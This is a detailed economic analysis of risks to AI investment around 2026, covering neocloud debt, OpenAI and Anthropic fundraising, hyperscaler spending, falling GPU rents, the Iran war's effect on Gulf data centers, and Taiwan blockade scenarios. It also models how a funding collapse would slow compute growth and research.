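Nvidia's guarantees are much larger, at up to $118 billion, but up to $105 billion of that covers rent on a single campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) notes that these guarantees take effect one building at a time from Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and that Nvidia has not yet had to pay on any guarantee. A failure at OpenAI would cost Nvidia far more than a failure at a typical neocloud.

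Microsoft is cutting its neocloud suppliers down to a few main ones. It has committed more than $80 billion to renting compute from other cloud companies, and its managers have complained about high costs and delays, according to an earlier article, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). At the time of that article, Microsoft had not decided which suppliers to drop. Microsoft doesn't lack money and wants to run more of its own data centers, so it seems to be changing who builds them rather than reducing its spending. But any neocloud it drops would lose a contract it would have borrowed against.

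### OpenAI struggled to raise money and Anthropic did not

OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in late October and then cut the target to about $20 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. OpenAI had $11 billion for the round by November 6 and about $15 billion by November 12.

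OpenAI's valuation fell by 11%, but the money it raised fell by half, so the valuation alone doesn't show most of the change.

The missing $15 billion equals about four months of OpenAI's operating losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times (2026). That is enough to cover nearly three years of such losses if all of it is available to spend. Its compute commitments are a bigger problem, at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or more than $180 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. That annual figure is over three times what it planned to spend in 2026.

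The sell-off was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter. Either a weak market or weak sales could explain its decision to wait until 2027 to go public. Until then it depends on private investors, and the largest in this round will likely come from the United Arab Emirates.

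Anthropic sold shares in the same weeks and had no such trouble. Investors ordered nearly seven times the number on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had suggested. News reports give different totals for the sale because they count different things. The final figures come from Anthropic's statement (Anthropic (2026)).

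| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | New shares sold on November 18 |
| $81.3 billion | The same, plus shares that the founders sold |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus 147 million extra shares that the banks bought |
| $107 billion | The $81.3 billion, plus a $26.0 billion private sale |
| $119.5 billion | All shares sold, including the extra shares and the private sale |
| $117.6 billion | Anthropic's part of the $119.5 billion, before fees |

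The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic or its suppliers, so 22% of the money was circular financing and is weak evidence of outside confidence. The other $91.6 billion is better evidence. The sell-off did have some effect on the sale, since some investors had valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion earlier in the autumn and it listed at $1.5 trillion. Its shares fell below the listing price at one point but were 45% above it by early December.

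Together, the two labs raised about $133 billion. Before the sell-off, they had hoped for about $130 billion, assuming Anthropic's listing raised the full $100 billion mentioned in press reports. The sell-off seems to have changed how the money was divided between the labs more than it changed the total.

### The hyperscalers' plans for 2027

The four largest hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their spending forecasts for all of 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had planned to rent.

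Alphabet has given the most specific account of its spending plans for 2027. 莊 reports that on October 28, three weeks into the sell-off, the company said it would spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026.

The estimates for the whole group are harder to compare because they cover different companies. Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the August figure, which *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the figure from TrendForce, a research firm. LaC News24 reports Bank of America's figure, and NDTV Profit reports the one from Jefferies, a brokerage.

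| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Companies | Capital spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kress | August | Five hyperscalers | About $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | October | Nine, including four from China | More than $1.5 trillion |
| Bank of America | November | Hyperscalers | Up to $1.163 trillion |
| Jefferies | November | Four hyperscalers | More than $1.04 trillion |

The November figures are lower than Kress's August figure, but this is weak evidence that the sell-off reduced expectations, because Kress was forecasting her own customers' spending and counted one more company than Jefferies did. TrendForce is more useful because it revised its own forecast, raising growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which added almost $100 billion.

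Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood thinks the investment cycle could end much earlier than companies plan, because borrowing costs and credit risks are rising. Even so, the four companies' 2027 spending would have to be about 30% below Jefferies' figure before it fell below 2026 spending and a funding pause began.

But they would need to borrow to reach that figure. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Even Microsoft, which still covers its own spending, has offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees. Companies that cut staff while raising their AI budgets are evidently putting AI spending first.

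SpaceX's plan may be the most exposed. The company intends to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. The increase is more than twice the $86 billion it raised in its stock market listing in June.

Nvidia's sales forecast is a weak sign of slower growth. Nvidia reported that its revenue grew 20% in the quarter ending October 25, to $115.8 billion. It forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter, a rise of 12%, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the forecast rise per week is only about 4%. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, and Nvidia's last quarter beat analysts' expectations by 6%, so the forecast could easily be too low. If growth does slow, shortages of parts may be part of the reason.

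### Which projects were late, and why

Several projects ran late or lost orders that autumn. Most published explanations involve construction, power or equipment rather than money.

| Project | What happened | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity Microsoft planned to rent | Part of it slipped to the first half of 2027 | Suppliers delivered late |
| IREN's data center for Microsoft | Start moved from late 2026 to January or February | Microsoft asked for different network equipment |
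| Oracle chips that Microsoft rented | Microsoft let the contract end | The chips were an older generation |
| Oracle's Project Lighthouse, Wisconsin | Opening before 2029 now looks unlikely; the plan was 2028 | Regulators took longer to approve the power grid |
| Oracle's New Mexico site | Oracle lacks permits for enough power | Permits |
| SoftBank's gas turbines | SoftBank canceled nearly 30% of its orders | It had ordered too many |

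A neocloud that can't borrow will deliver late, so a missed delivery can have a financial cause. Microsoft has not said why each supplier was behind, so the sell-off may have partly caused some of the delays. Microsoft also withdrew from data center projects it considered risky.

In Oracle's case, the delays seem to have caused the money problems. Oracle had expected profits from Lighthouse to help repay debt on a Texas data center. If Lighthouse opens in 2029, it will have only about a year to earn money before that debt falls due. Traders have sold some of the Texas debt at about 90 cents on the dollar, and some of the New Mexico debt at about 80 cents. Lenders who have lost that much on projects without power will probably want to see the power connection before they lend again.

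SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest backers, had reserved gas turbines to power its US data centers. On November 6 Elon Musk wrote that SoftBank was defaulting on the orders, and SoftBank's shares fell more than 10%, as 虎嗅网's *违约与天价大单齐飞，燃气轮机一机难求、二手货遭疯抢* (2026) reports. Four days later SoftBank announced a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion), mostly on deposits it could not get back. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) describes the loss as the cost of changing its procurement plans, so it was not a default.

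The numbers support SoftBank's account. It had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, nearly 50% more than it needed, according to Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*. A 30% cut leaves about 9.1 gigawatts, close to the 9.2 gigawatts of the power plant it still plans to build. Developers often order too many turbines because long waiting lists make it risky to order too few. Still, SoftBank had borrowed $11 billion at nearly 10% interest in September, and a company that could borrow at a lower rate might have kept the spare turbines and resold them later.

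One case did result from a lack of money, but it began before the sell-off. OnePWR, a Texas equipment supplier, had ordered 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators and could not pay for them. Anthropic took over the order in late September for $3.4 billion, and the generators will still power data centers.

### Did chip rents fall because demand fell?

Chip rents should react faster than budgets, because some owners can change their prices daily. Rents had been rising for about a year. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In mid-November, Kress said that customers were renewing contracts for chips of that generation at up to twice the original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals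 Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)).

Chip rents then fell. In late November SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of B200 and B300 chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. On December 4 SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, and that this was the first monthly fall on record for many contracts.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in GPU prices to new supply. For most of 2026, labs and hyperscalers tied up almost all new chips in five-year contracts, so smaller customers could hardly rent any for shorter periods. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that several new sources are now arriving at once: an Nvidia program is adding more than 600 megawatts, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented.

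Musk says that rents are still rising for large clusters with fast networks and falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. But he also publicly asked to rent GB300s that were already running, so that SpaceX could use more of its Colossus 2 data center for training. SpaceX would be unlikely to do this if it were cutting its training plans.

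However, Anthropic reportedly will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips from SpaceX, which is offering them to others at about $5 an hour each. At that price, the chips would bring in $2.2 billion a year, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). This is about 6% of the roughly $37 billion a year that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all its capacity is running, so Anthropic may just be replacing old chips. josiahwaters sees the discounts as the start of a glut and notes that H100 rents fell 4.2% in a month on an index of actual trades.

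So far, new supply seems to explain the fall in rents better than weak demand does. If B300 rents had risen 60% and then fell 10%, they would still be 44% above where they started, which doesn't look like a collapse in demand. But falling rents are the same problem for an owner with debts, whatever the cause. If rents keep falling in 2027, lenders will lend less against each chip, and neoclouds will have to cut their orders even if every machine is busy.

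### Which figures from 2027 would reveal a real cut

Lost confidence did lead investors to withhold money from the borrowers they trusted least during the sell-off, but there isn't yet evidence that this slowed AI. In the middle of the sell-off, Alphabet still expected to spend much more in 2027, and no hyperscaler cited a lack of money as a reason to spend less. Total orders are still likely to be affected, because weaker buyers are a large part of the market. In the last quarter, customers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center sales. If those sales halved and the hyperscalers' orders stayed the same, Nvidia's data center revenue would fall by 22%.

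Early signs would appear in orders and budgets, well before anyone had less compute.

| Figure | What would suggest a cut | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' budgets for 2027, due early in the year | The four largest plan well under $1 trillion | Late buildings or missing parts |
| Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers | A fall from the current $390 billion | Nvidia has already secured enough memory chips |
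| Nvidia's sales to other customers | A fall below $47.5 billion a quarter | Hyperscalers buy the chips instead |
| Rents for large clusters on long contracts | A fall while machines stand idle | A newer chip makes old ones less attractive |
| Microsoft's delayed capacity | Still missing in July, with suppliers unable to borrow | Power or construction problems |
| Labs' compute contracts | OpenAI or Anthropic delays or renegotiates payments | A move to a cheaper supplier |

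A cut in spending would affect the labs' own compute only after a delay. Anthropic books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so an order it skipped in November 2026 would not leave a gap until between November 2027 and May 2028.

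## How could war cut off money or chips?

A war can hold back AI by damaging data centers, leaving a region's investors unable to pay, making energy and credit more expensive, or stopping the supply of chips. The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, has damaged data centers and made credit more expensive. But Gulf investors kept buying into AI companies, and chip production kept growing. A war over Taiwan would be far worse for AI, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwanese factories.

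### Damaged data centers in the Gulf

The war started with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A strike close to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting.

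Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones so that customers can keep working in one zone if another fails. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and the drones hit two. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. By mid-September AWS still couldn't restore Bahrain or one of the Emirati zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Most customers in Bahrain had moved out after the March strike, but AWS had run out of ways to recover what the rest still had there. It plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months.

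This probably did little harm to frontier AI. The known victims were ordinary cloud customers, including banks. The US has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country, according to Stanford University's AI Index, summarized in *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026).

The Gulf matters more for what companies plan to build there. The Emirati company G42 is leading the construction of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to spread most of it across the country. They are also considering putting some buildings underground and adding missile and drone interceptors. These changes aren't final, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. Builders are continuing the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called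 Stargate UAE, and expect to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming the cluster as a potential target.

Builders have also carried on with contracted work elsewhere in the Gulf, but new commitments have become harder to get. The autumn sell-off had the same effect. EnterpriseAM found no broad work stoppages on more than $100 billion of AI projects, although insurance costs had risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, had caused some delays. But Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure, had heard from several international developers that their boards were now more cautious about further investment in the region. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment through 2030, of which only $2 billion was new.

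Hardening data centers against attack would also cost money, and a missile might still get through. In the earlier example of a gigawatt of data center capacity costing $50 billion, if hardening raised the cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment by half, the data centers would have to earn about $0.9 billion, or 8%, more a year.

Even so, losing the whole campus would barely change the world's total. Companies are spending enough in 2026 to buy roughly 20 gigawatts, so the campus's 5 gigawatts is about three months' worth. Most of the chips could probably go elsewhere, since the chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC considers chips scarcer than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. US policy may do as much as Iranian drones to keep data centers out of the Gulf. President Donald Trump has threatened a huge tax on US companies that build data centers abroad, according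 to 徐's *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性* (2026).

### Gulf investors kept spending

A war that cuts oil exports could force Gulf governments to keep their money at home, but that didn't happen in the first months of the Iran war. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest governments' savings, committed a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global SWF research figures in Khaleej Times' *Gulf sovereign funds defy Iran war jitters, commit record Dh198 billion* (2026). Almost half went to the US. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) notes that this included funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI.

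The record includes deals made after the war began. The five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). Only Qatar's fund slowed down. But $6 billion of the total went to buying a Chinese game developer, so not all of it was AI money.

Investment had weakened a little by the autumn. Global SWF counted $102 billion invested in nine months by a wider group, state-owned investors across the Middle East and North Africa. At that pace 2026 would end well below 2025 but would still be the second-highest year on record. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026) also reports budget deficits of $23.1 billion in Kuwait and $5.8 billion in Qatar, which may lead both governments to draw on their funds.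 Together the deficits are less than 0.5% of the $6.1 trillion that the region's sovereign funds manage. But each government can draw only on its own funds, and the deficits would grow if the strait stayed closed.

If this money stopped, the hyperscalers would hardly be affected. Technology received almost 30% of the $102 billion, or about $40 billion a year, and that includes much besides AI, while worldwide AI spending is around $1 trillion a year. The labs would be affected more, because they rely on a few investors who can invest very large sums. OpenAI was counting on the UAE for the largest investment in its autumn round.

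The UAE also has reasons to keep investing that have little to do with profit. It agreed to invest in American data centers for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for access to Nvidia's chips, and it might lose that access if it stopped. But in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and funds in the region not to give finance, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

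### Oil prices and interest rates

In late October the price of Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, was at its highest since April. Higher oil prices tend to raise inflation, and lenders who expect inflation ask for more interest. But The Business Times reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had just fallen below 5% for the first time in a month, because nervous investors were buying bonds for safety.

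The direct cost to data centers is modest. Oil generates very little US electricity, and running a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $0.9 billion a year. If that running cost doubled, the total yearly cost of a gigawatt would rise by about 8%. A one-point rise in interest rates, from 10% to 11%, would raise the yearly repayment from $11.0 billion to about $11.4 billion, or 3%.

Share prices are much more sensitive. In the earlier valuation formula, with 7% growth, the same one-point rise cuts a company's value by 25%. A company that needs to sell shares or refinance its debt therefore suffers far more than one that has already borrowed.

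The Iran war has probably harmed AI most by making credit more expensive, which affected even borrowers with no buildings within range of a drone. But higher borrowing costs can't have been the main cause of the autumn sell-off, since the Nasdaq set a record on October 6, more than seven months into the war. They seem instead to have worsened an existing weakness at companies such as CoreWeave that had borrowed heavily.

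Chip supply held up. On October 15 TSMC forecast that its sales would grow 44% in 2026, up from its July forecast of slightly more than 40%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

### How much AI depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, according to the AI Index. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put Taiwan's share of "high-end chips" at 97% in a January 2026 speech quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance 'biggest threat to world economy,' says Bessent*. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share at 62% in a report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), but its figure is for 2024 capacity to make all cutting-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), including phone and PC processors from other manufacturers. Bessent's figure is probably more accurate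 for AI chips.

TSMC also has factories abroad, but the processors made there may be unfinished. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a shared base. A New York Times investigation, summarized in Liberty Times' *台灣晶片核心地位關稅大刀難撼動* (2026), found that TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first Nvidia AI chip in October 2025 but had to send it to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade of Taiwan would have stopped that chip too.

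### What a blockade or a war would cost

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. It could also blockade the island, perhaps by announcing that Chinese customs officers must inspect every ship. Bloomberg Economics has modeled both cases.

Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that industries using chips would cut output in line with the shortage, since a car that lacks one chip can't leave the factory. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics would therefore fall by 60% and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own chips and shipping through East Asia would break down. Outside China, production of advanced electronics would then fall by 75% and production of cars and home electronics by 65%.

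Bloomberg then estimates how the losses spread to suppliers such as metal producers. It calculates the harm from lost trade separately and keeps only the larger of the two shocks for each industry, to avoid counting the same loss twice. Finally, it adds a shock to financial markets.

The research organization Institute for Economics and Peace has published lower blockade figures on its website, Vision of Humanity. CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026) describes a later study, from June.

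| Estimate | Event | Loss of world output in the first year | Assumptions or details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Blockade | 5.3% | Lasts a year; the US and China impose 50% tariffs on each other |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | US–China war | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | Counted as a year; no trade between the two; no nuclear weapons or attacks on either's homeland |
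| Study reported in June 2026 | US–China war | Over 8% | The European Union loses about $2 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) | Taiwan loses nearly 40% of its output and China 7% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Full-scale conflict | $10 trillion | No percentage or period given |

The two blockade estimates differ in how they divide the damage, as well as in the total. Bloomberg estimates that Taiwan would lose only 12.5% of its output, so in its model much more of the damage falls on countries that buy chips. The Institute's figures also seem to be older, since they imply a world economy of about $96 trillion, compared with $110 trillion in Bloomberg's.

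The estimated losses depend heavily on the assumptions. Bloomberg thinks a war might last only a few months and a blockade would end well within a year, which would reduce the losses. But if every factory that needs chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world output. In its earlier estimate, published in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the 10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, Bloomberg assumed that a war would cut production of advanced electronics by 85%, because the world would also lose much of South Korea's output. A 2022 McKinsey study commissioned by the chip industry put the loss to the US economy at 11%, compared with 6.6% in Bloomberg's war scenario.

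None of these estimates is specific to AI, and most of the lost output is phones, cars and machinery. Bloomberg warns that its 6.6% figure for the US may be too low because share prices and capital spending there depend heavily on optimism about AI. A slump in AI investment would add to that loss.

### How soon other factories could replace Taiwan's

Stocks of chips wouldn't last long. Bloomberg expects them to run out within weeks of a blockade, while the McKinsey study found that most large US technology companies held enough for a few months. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that chips are harder to stockpile than oil and harder to replace. A company that switches chips may have to redesign its software and have it certified again.

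AI data centers may have a larger reserve of chips than carmakers, because only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If most of the rest were outside Taiwan, installing them would have raised the running total by 25% to 67% after shipments stopped.

After that, the world would depend on factories elsewhere. TSMC expects its second Arizona plant to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and its second Japanese plant in 2028 (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！*, 2026). A third Arizona plant could follow in 2028 at the earliest, but TSMC is opening about 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad (周, *台積電法說四大焦點*, 2026). So Taiwan's share will fall slowly, if at all. The chip industry's study projected that the US would make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030.

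Published guesses about how long it would take to fully replace Taiwan's chip production range from 20 months to decades. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay by a writer who disclaims expertise on China, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Chatham House expects alternative sources to take decades to build. Epoch AI's essay gives a lead time of four to five years for a new advanced chip factory, which seems a more useful starting point, but that figure is for peacetime. After a war, builders would be competing for equipment, and many of the engineers who know how to run such a factory would be in Taiwan.

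A blockade that left the factories intact would be much less serious. Production could restart once ships moved again, although Bloomberg thinks factories idled by a lack of materials might need months to resume exports. A six-month blockade might then deprive AI developers of most of a year's chips.

China wouldn't necessarily gain from the shortage. Its chip factories would be harder to cut off, but they are less advanced, and it relies on Taiwan for much of its compute. The US would almost certainly stop selling it chips. The essay on war timelines suggests that the US might therefore keep a good part of its lead, unless a settlement gave China access to TSMC's output or technology.

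### How likely is a conflict over Taiwan?

The same essay cites a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030, both from Manifold, a prediction market site that mostly uses play money. The essay is undated, but it gives Chinese President Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author thought that these markets probably didn't count blockades and that 22% was a bit high.

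In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics judged that war over Taiwan was probably not imminent, though it thought the risk was rising. It assigned a low probability to both an invasion and a total blockade, without giving percentages. Of its five scenarios for the next five years, it considered the most likely to be a further rise in tension, such as a collision between Chinese and Taiwanese forces. That would reduce world output by only 0.2%.

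These probabilities conflict with some of the crash forecasts. An invasion would very likely halve AI investment, if only because there would be few chips to buy. Manifold's 37% is therefore incompatible with Erich Grunewald's 2023 estimate of a 5% chance that yearly AI investment falls by half before 2030. Even a third of Manifold's figure would be more than double Grunewald's. Perhaps the market is too pessimistic about Taiwan, but forecasts of an AI crash that consider only profits and share prices leave out one of the larger risks.

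### A shortage of money and a shortage of chips

In a financial crash, chip factories keep running but lose customers, so chips become cheaper to buy and rent. Companies that still have money can then get more compute for it. Microsoft, for example, can pay for its data centers from its own operations, so it could buy more chips with the same budget. If war stopped Taiwan's factories, even Microsoft would find very few new chips to buy.

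The table adds two cases to the earlier calculation of how the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would grow if spending stayed flat or halved. The last row assumes that factories outside Taiwan could supply a tenth of what the world bought in 2025, but that share is a guess.

| What happens in the following year | New compute (H100-equivalents) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 17 million | 87% |
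| Spending halves | 9 million | 43% |
| Spending halves and chipmakers also cut prices by a fifth | 11 million | 54% |
| Taiwan's output stops | 1.3 million | 7% |

So a disastrous year for investors would still add several times as much compute as a year without Taiwan's chips. If one chip in 15 failed each year, the total in the last row wouldn't grow.

Existing data centers would keep running through a funding crash or a wartime chip shortage, as long as they had power and spare parts. In a crash, old chips lose value just when lenders want to seize and sell them. In a shortage, no newer models arrive to undercut the old chips, so the price of renting them could rise, and a neocloud that looked close to default might have chips worth more than its debt. This isn't certain, because a wartime recession would reduce some of the demand. But lenders with a claim on chips would probably do better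 than those with a claim on an unfinished building.

AI labs could also outbid other users for the remaining chips, but only if they still had their investors' money. The five largest labs had between 38% and 51% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so even taking all of it would give them only two to two and a half times as much as before.

Investors who change their minds can restore funding within months, but a destroyed chip factory takes years to rebuild. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a market crash as well. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth a combined $14 trillion when Bloomberg wrote its report, and many of them would have little to sell. Hyperscalers would then cut capital spending even if they had plenty of cash, because they could get enough chips for only a few new data centers.

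## How much would a funding collapse slow AI progress?

Even if companies halved their spending on chips and data centers, the world's compute would keep growing. But a lab short of cash can take chips away from its researchers, so AI research would probably suffer more than total compute would. The size of the slowdown would then depend largely on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without a growing supply of compute, and the evidence on that conflicts.

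### A simple model of total compute

The earlier one-year calculation can be extended to compare longer paths for spending:

next year's compute = this year's compute + spending × compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the stock was 100 units at the end of that year, buyers added about 67 of them during it. This example assumes that each dollar buys 30% more compute every year and that all chips stay in use. If spending grows 70% a year, as it recently has at the hyperscalers, buyers add another 147 units in year 1.

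| Year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending stays flat | Spending halves and stays there | Spending halves for two years, then recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 247 | 187 | 143 | 143 |
| 2 | 573 | 299 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,293 | 446 | 273 | 346 |
| 4 | – | 636 | 368 | 670 |
| 5 | – | 884 | 492 | 1,385 |
| 6 | – | 1,206 | 653 | – |
| 7 | – | – | 862 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 1,134 | – |

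Dashes mark the years after the stock has passed 1,000. The stock passes 1,000 in year 3 if spending grows, in year 6 if it stays flat, and in year 8 if it is permanently halved. A permanent halving therefore delays tenfold growth by five years compared with growing spending.

A temporary halving of spending does much less harm. In the last column, spending returns to its old level in year 3 and then grows 70% a year again. The stock passes 1,000 in year 5, only two years late, because it keeps growing while spending is down and chips are cheaper by the time spending recovers.

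Even these delays may be overestimates, because spending probably can't grow 70% a year for much longer. At that rate, it would rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $4.9 trillion in 2029, more than 4% of world output. If spending would have grown 30% a year without a collapse, the stock would have passed 1,000 in year 4, and a permanent halving would delay that by four years.

Retired chips push the other way. If every chip lasted five years, the stock in the permanently halved case would pass 1,000 in year 9. If chips lasted three years, it would take until year 10, and the worst moment would come in year 3, when the large batch from the last boom year retired all at once. The stock would grow only 4% that year. (This assumes that the stock had also tripled in each earlier year.)

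Owners would probably keep old chips for longer after a crash, though, because the chips cost little to run and would compete with fewer new ones. An owner short of electricity might still replace them, since new chips do more work with the same power.

Year 1 in the table is the year in which deliveries fall, which could be a year or more after investors lose confidence.

### Why research could shrink while total compute grows

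A lab uses much the same chips for research and for serving customers, and it can reassign them within weeks or months. When money is short, it has a strong reason to move chips from research to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than six dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, while its research could earn money only through later models.

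*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs make this switch on purpose to slow AI down. In its example, the share of a lab's compute spent on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% serves customers after the switch. The starting figure of 66% is close to Anthropic's actual share for research and internal use.

Suppose a funding collapse forced the same change on a lab with 100 units of compute, cutting the share used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Suppose also that the lab's total compute then grew only 43% a year, like the world's in the halved case. After one year the lab would have 143 units, but its research compute would have fallen from 66 units to 29. If the share stayed at 20%, research compute would not get back to 66 units until year 4.

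The cut would fall mainly on experiments, because final training runs are a small part of a lab's budget.

Moving chips from research to serving customers is profitable only if customers are waiting for more compute. They were in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity. If lenders withdrew while demand stayed strong, labs could make good money from the chips they moved. But if the crash came because customers were leaving, a lab would earn little from the move and might as well leave the chips with its researchers for as long as it could pay the rent.

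Outsiders could miss a slowdown at first, because labs have models they have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December, reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A lab that had stopped most of its research could therefore still release a much better model a few months later, if it judged the model safe.

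Compute records would be a better measure of a slowdown than product launches. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publicly report how they allocate their compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Cheap compute after a crash

A crash would also leave machines idle, and labs that still had money could rent them cheaply. Once an owner has paid for a data center, any rent above the running cost is better than none. In the earlier example, a gigawatt has to earn about $11.9 billion a year to repay its cost and keep running, of which only $0.9 billion is the running cost. Rents could in theory fall by more than 90% before owners would do better to switch the machines off.

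Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, thinks frontier training could continue on fairly modest revenue. He estimates that it would be enough for one company to have 2 to 4 gigawatts for training by 2030 and the same again for inference, which $40 billion to $80 billion of yearly revenue should cover. OpenAI expected about $20 billion of revenue a year at the time.

At the costs used above, 4 to 8 gigawatts would come to $48 billion to $95 billion a year at full price, so Nesov's figure is reasonable if rents fall a little, although it leaves nothing for salaries. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion in October 2026. If it kept spending 55% of that on compute, it could pay for about 3.7 gigawatts, which is already close to the bottom of his range.

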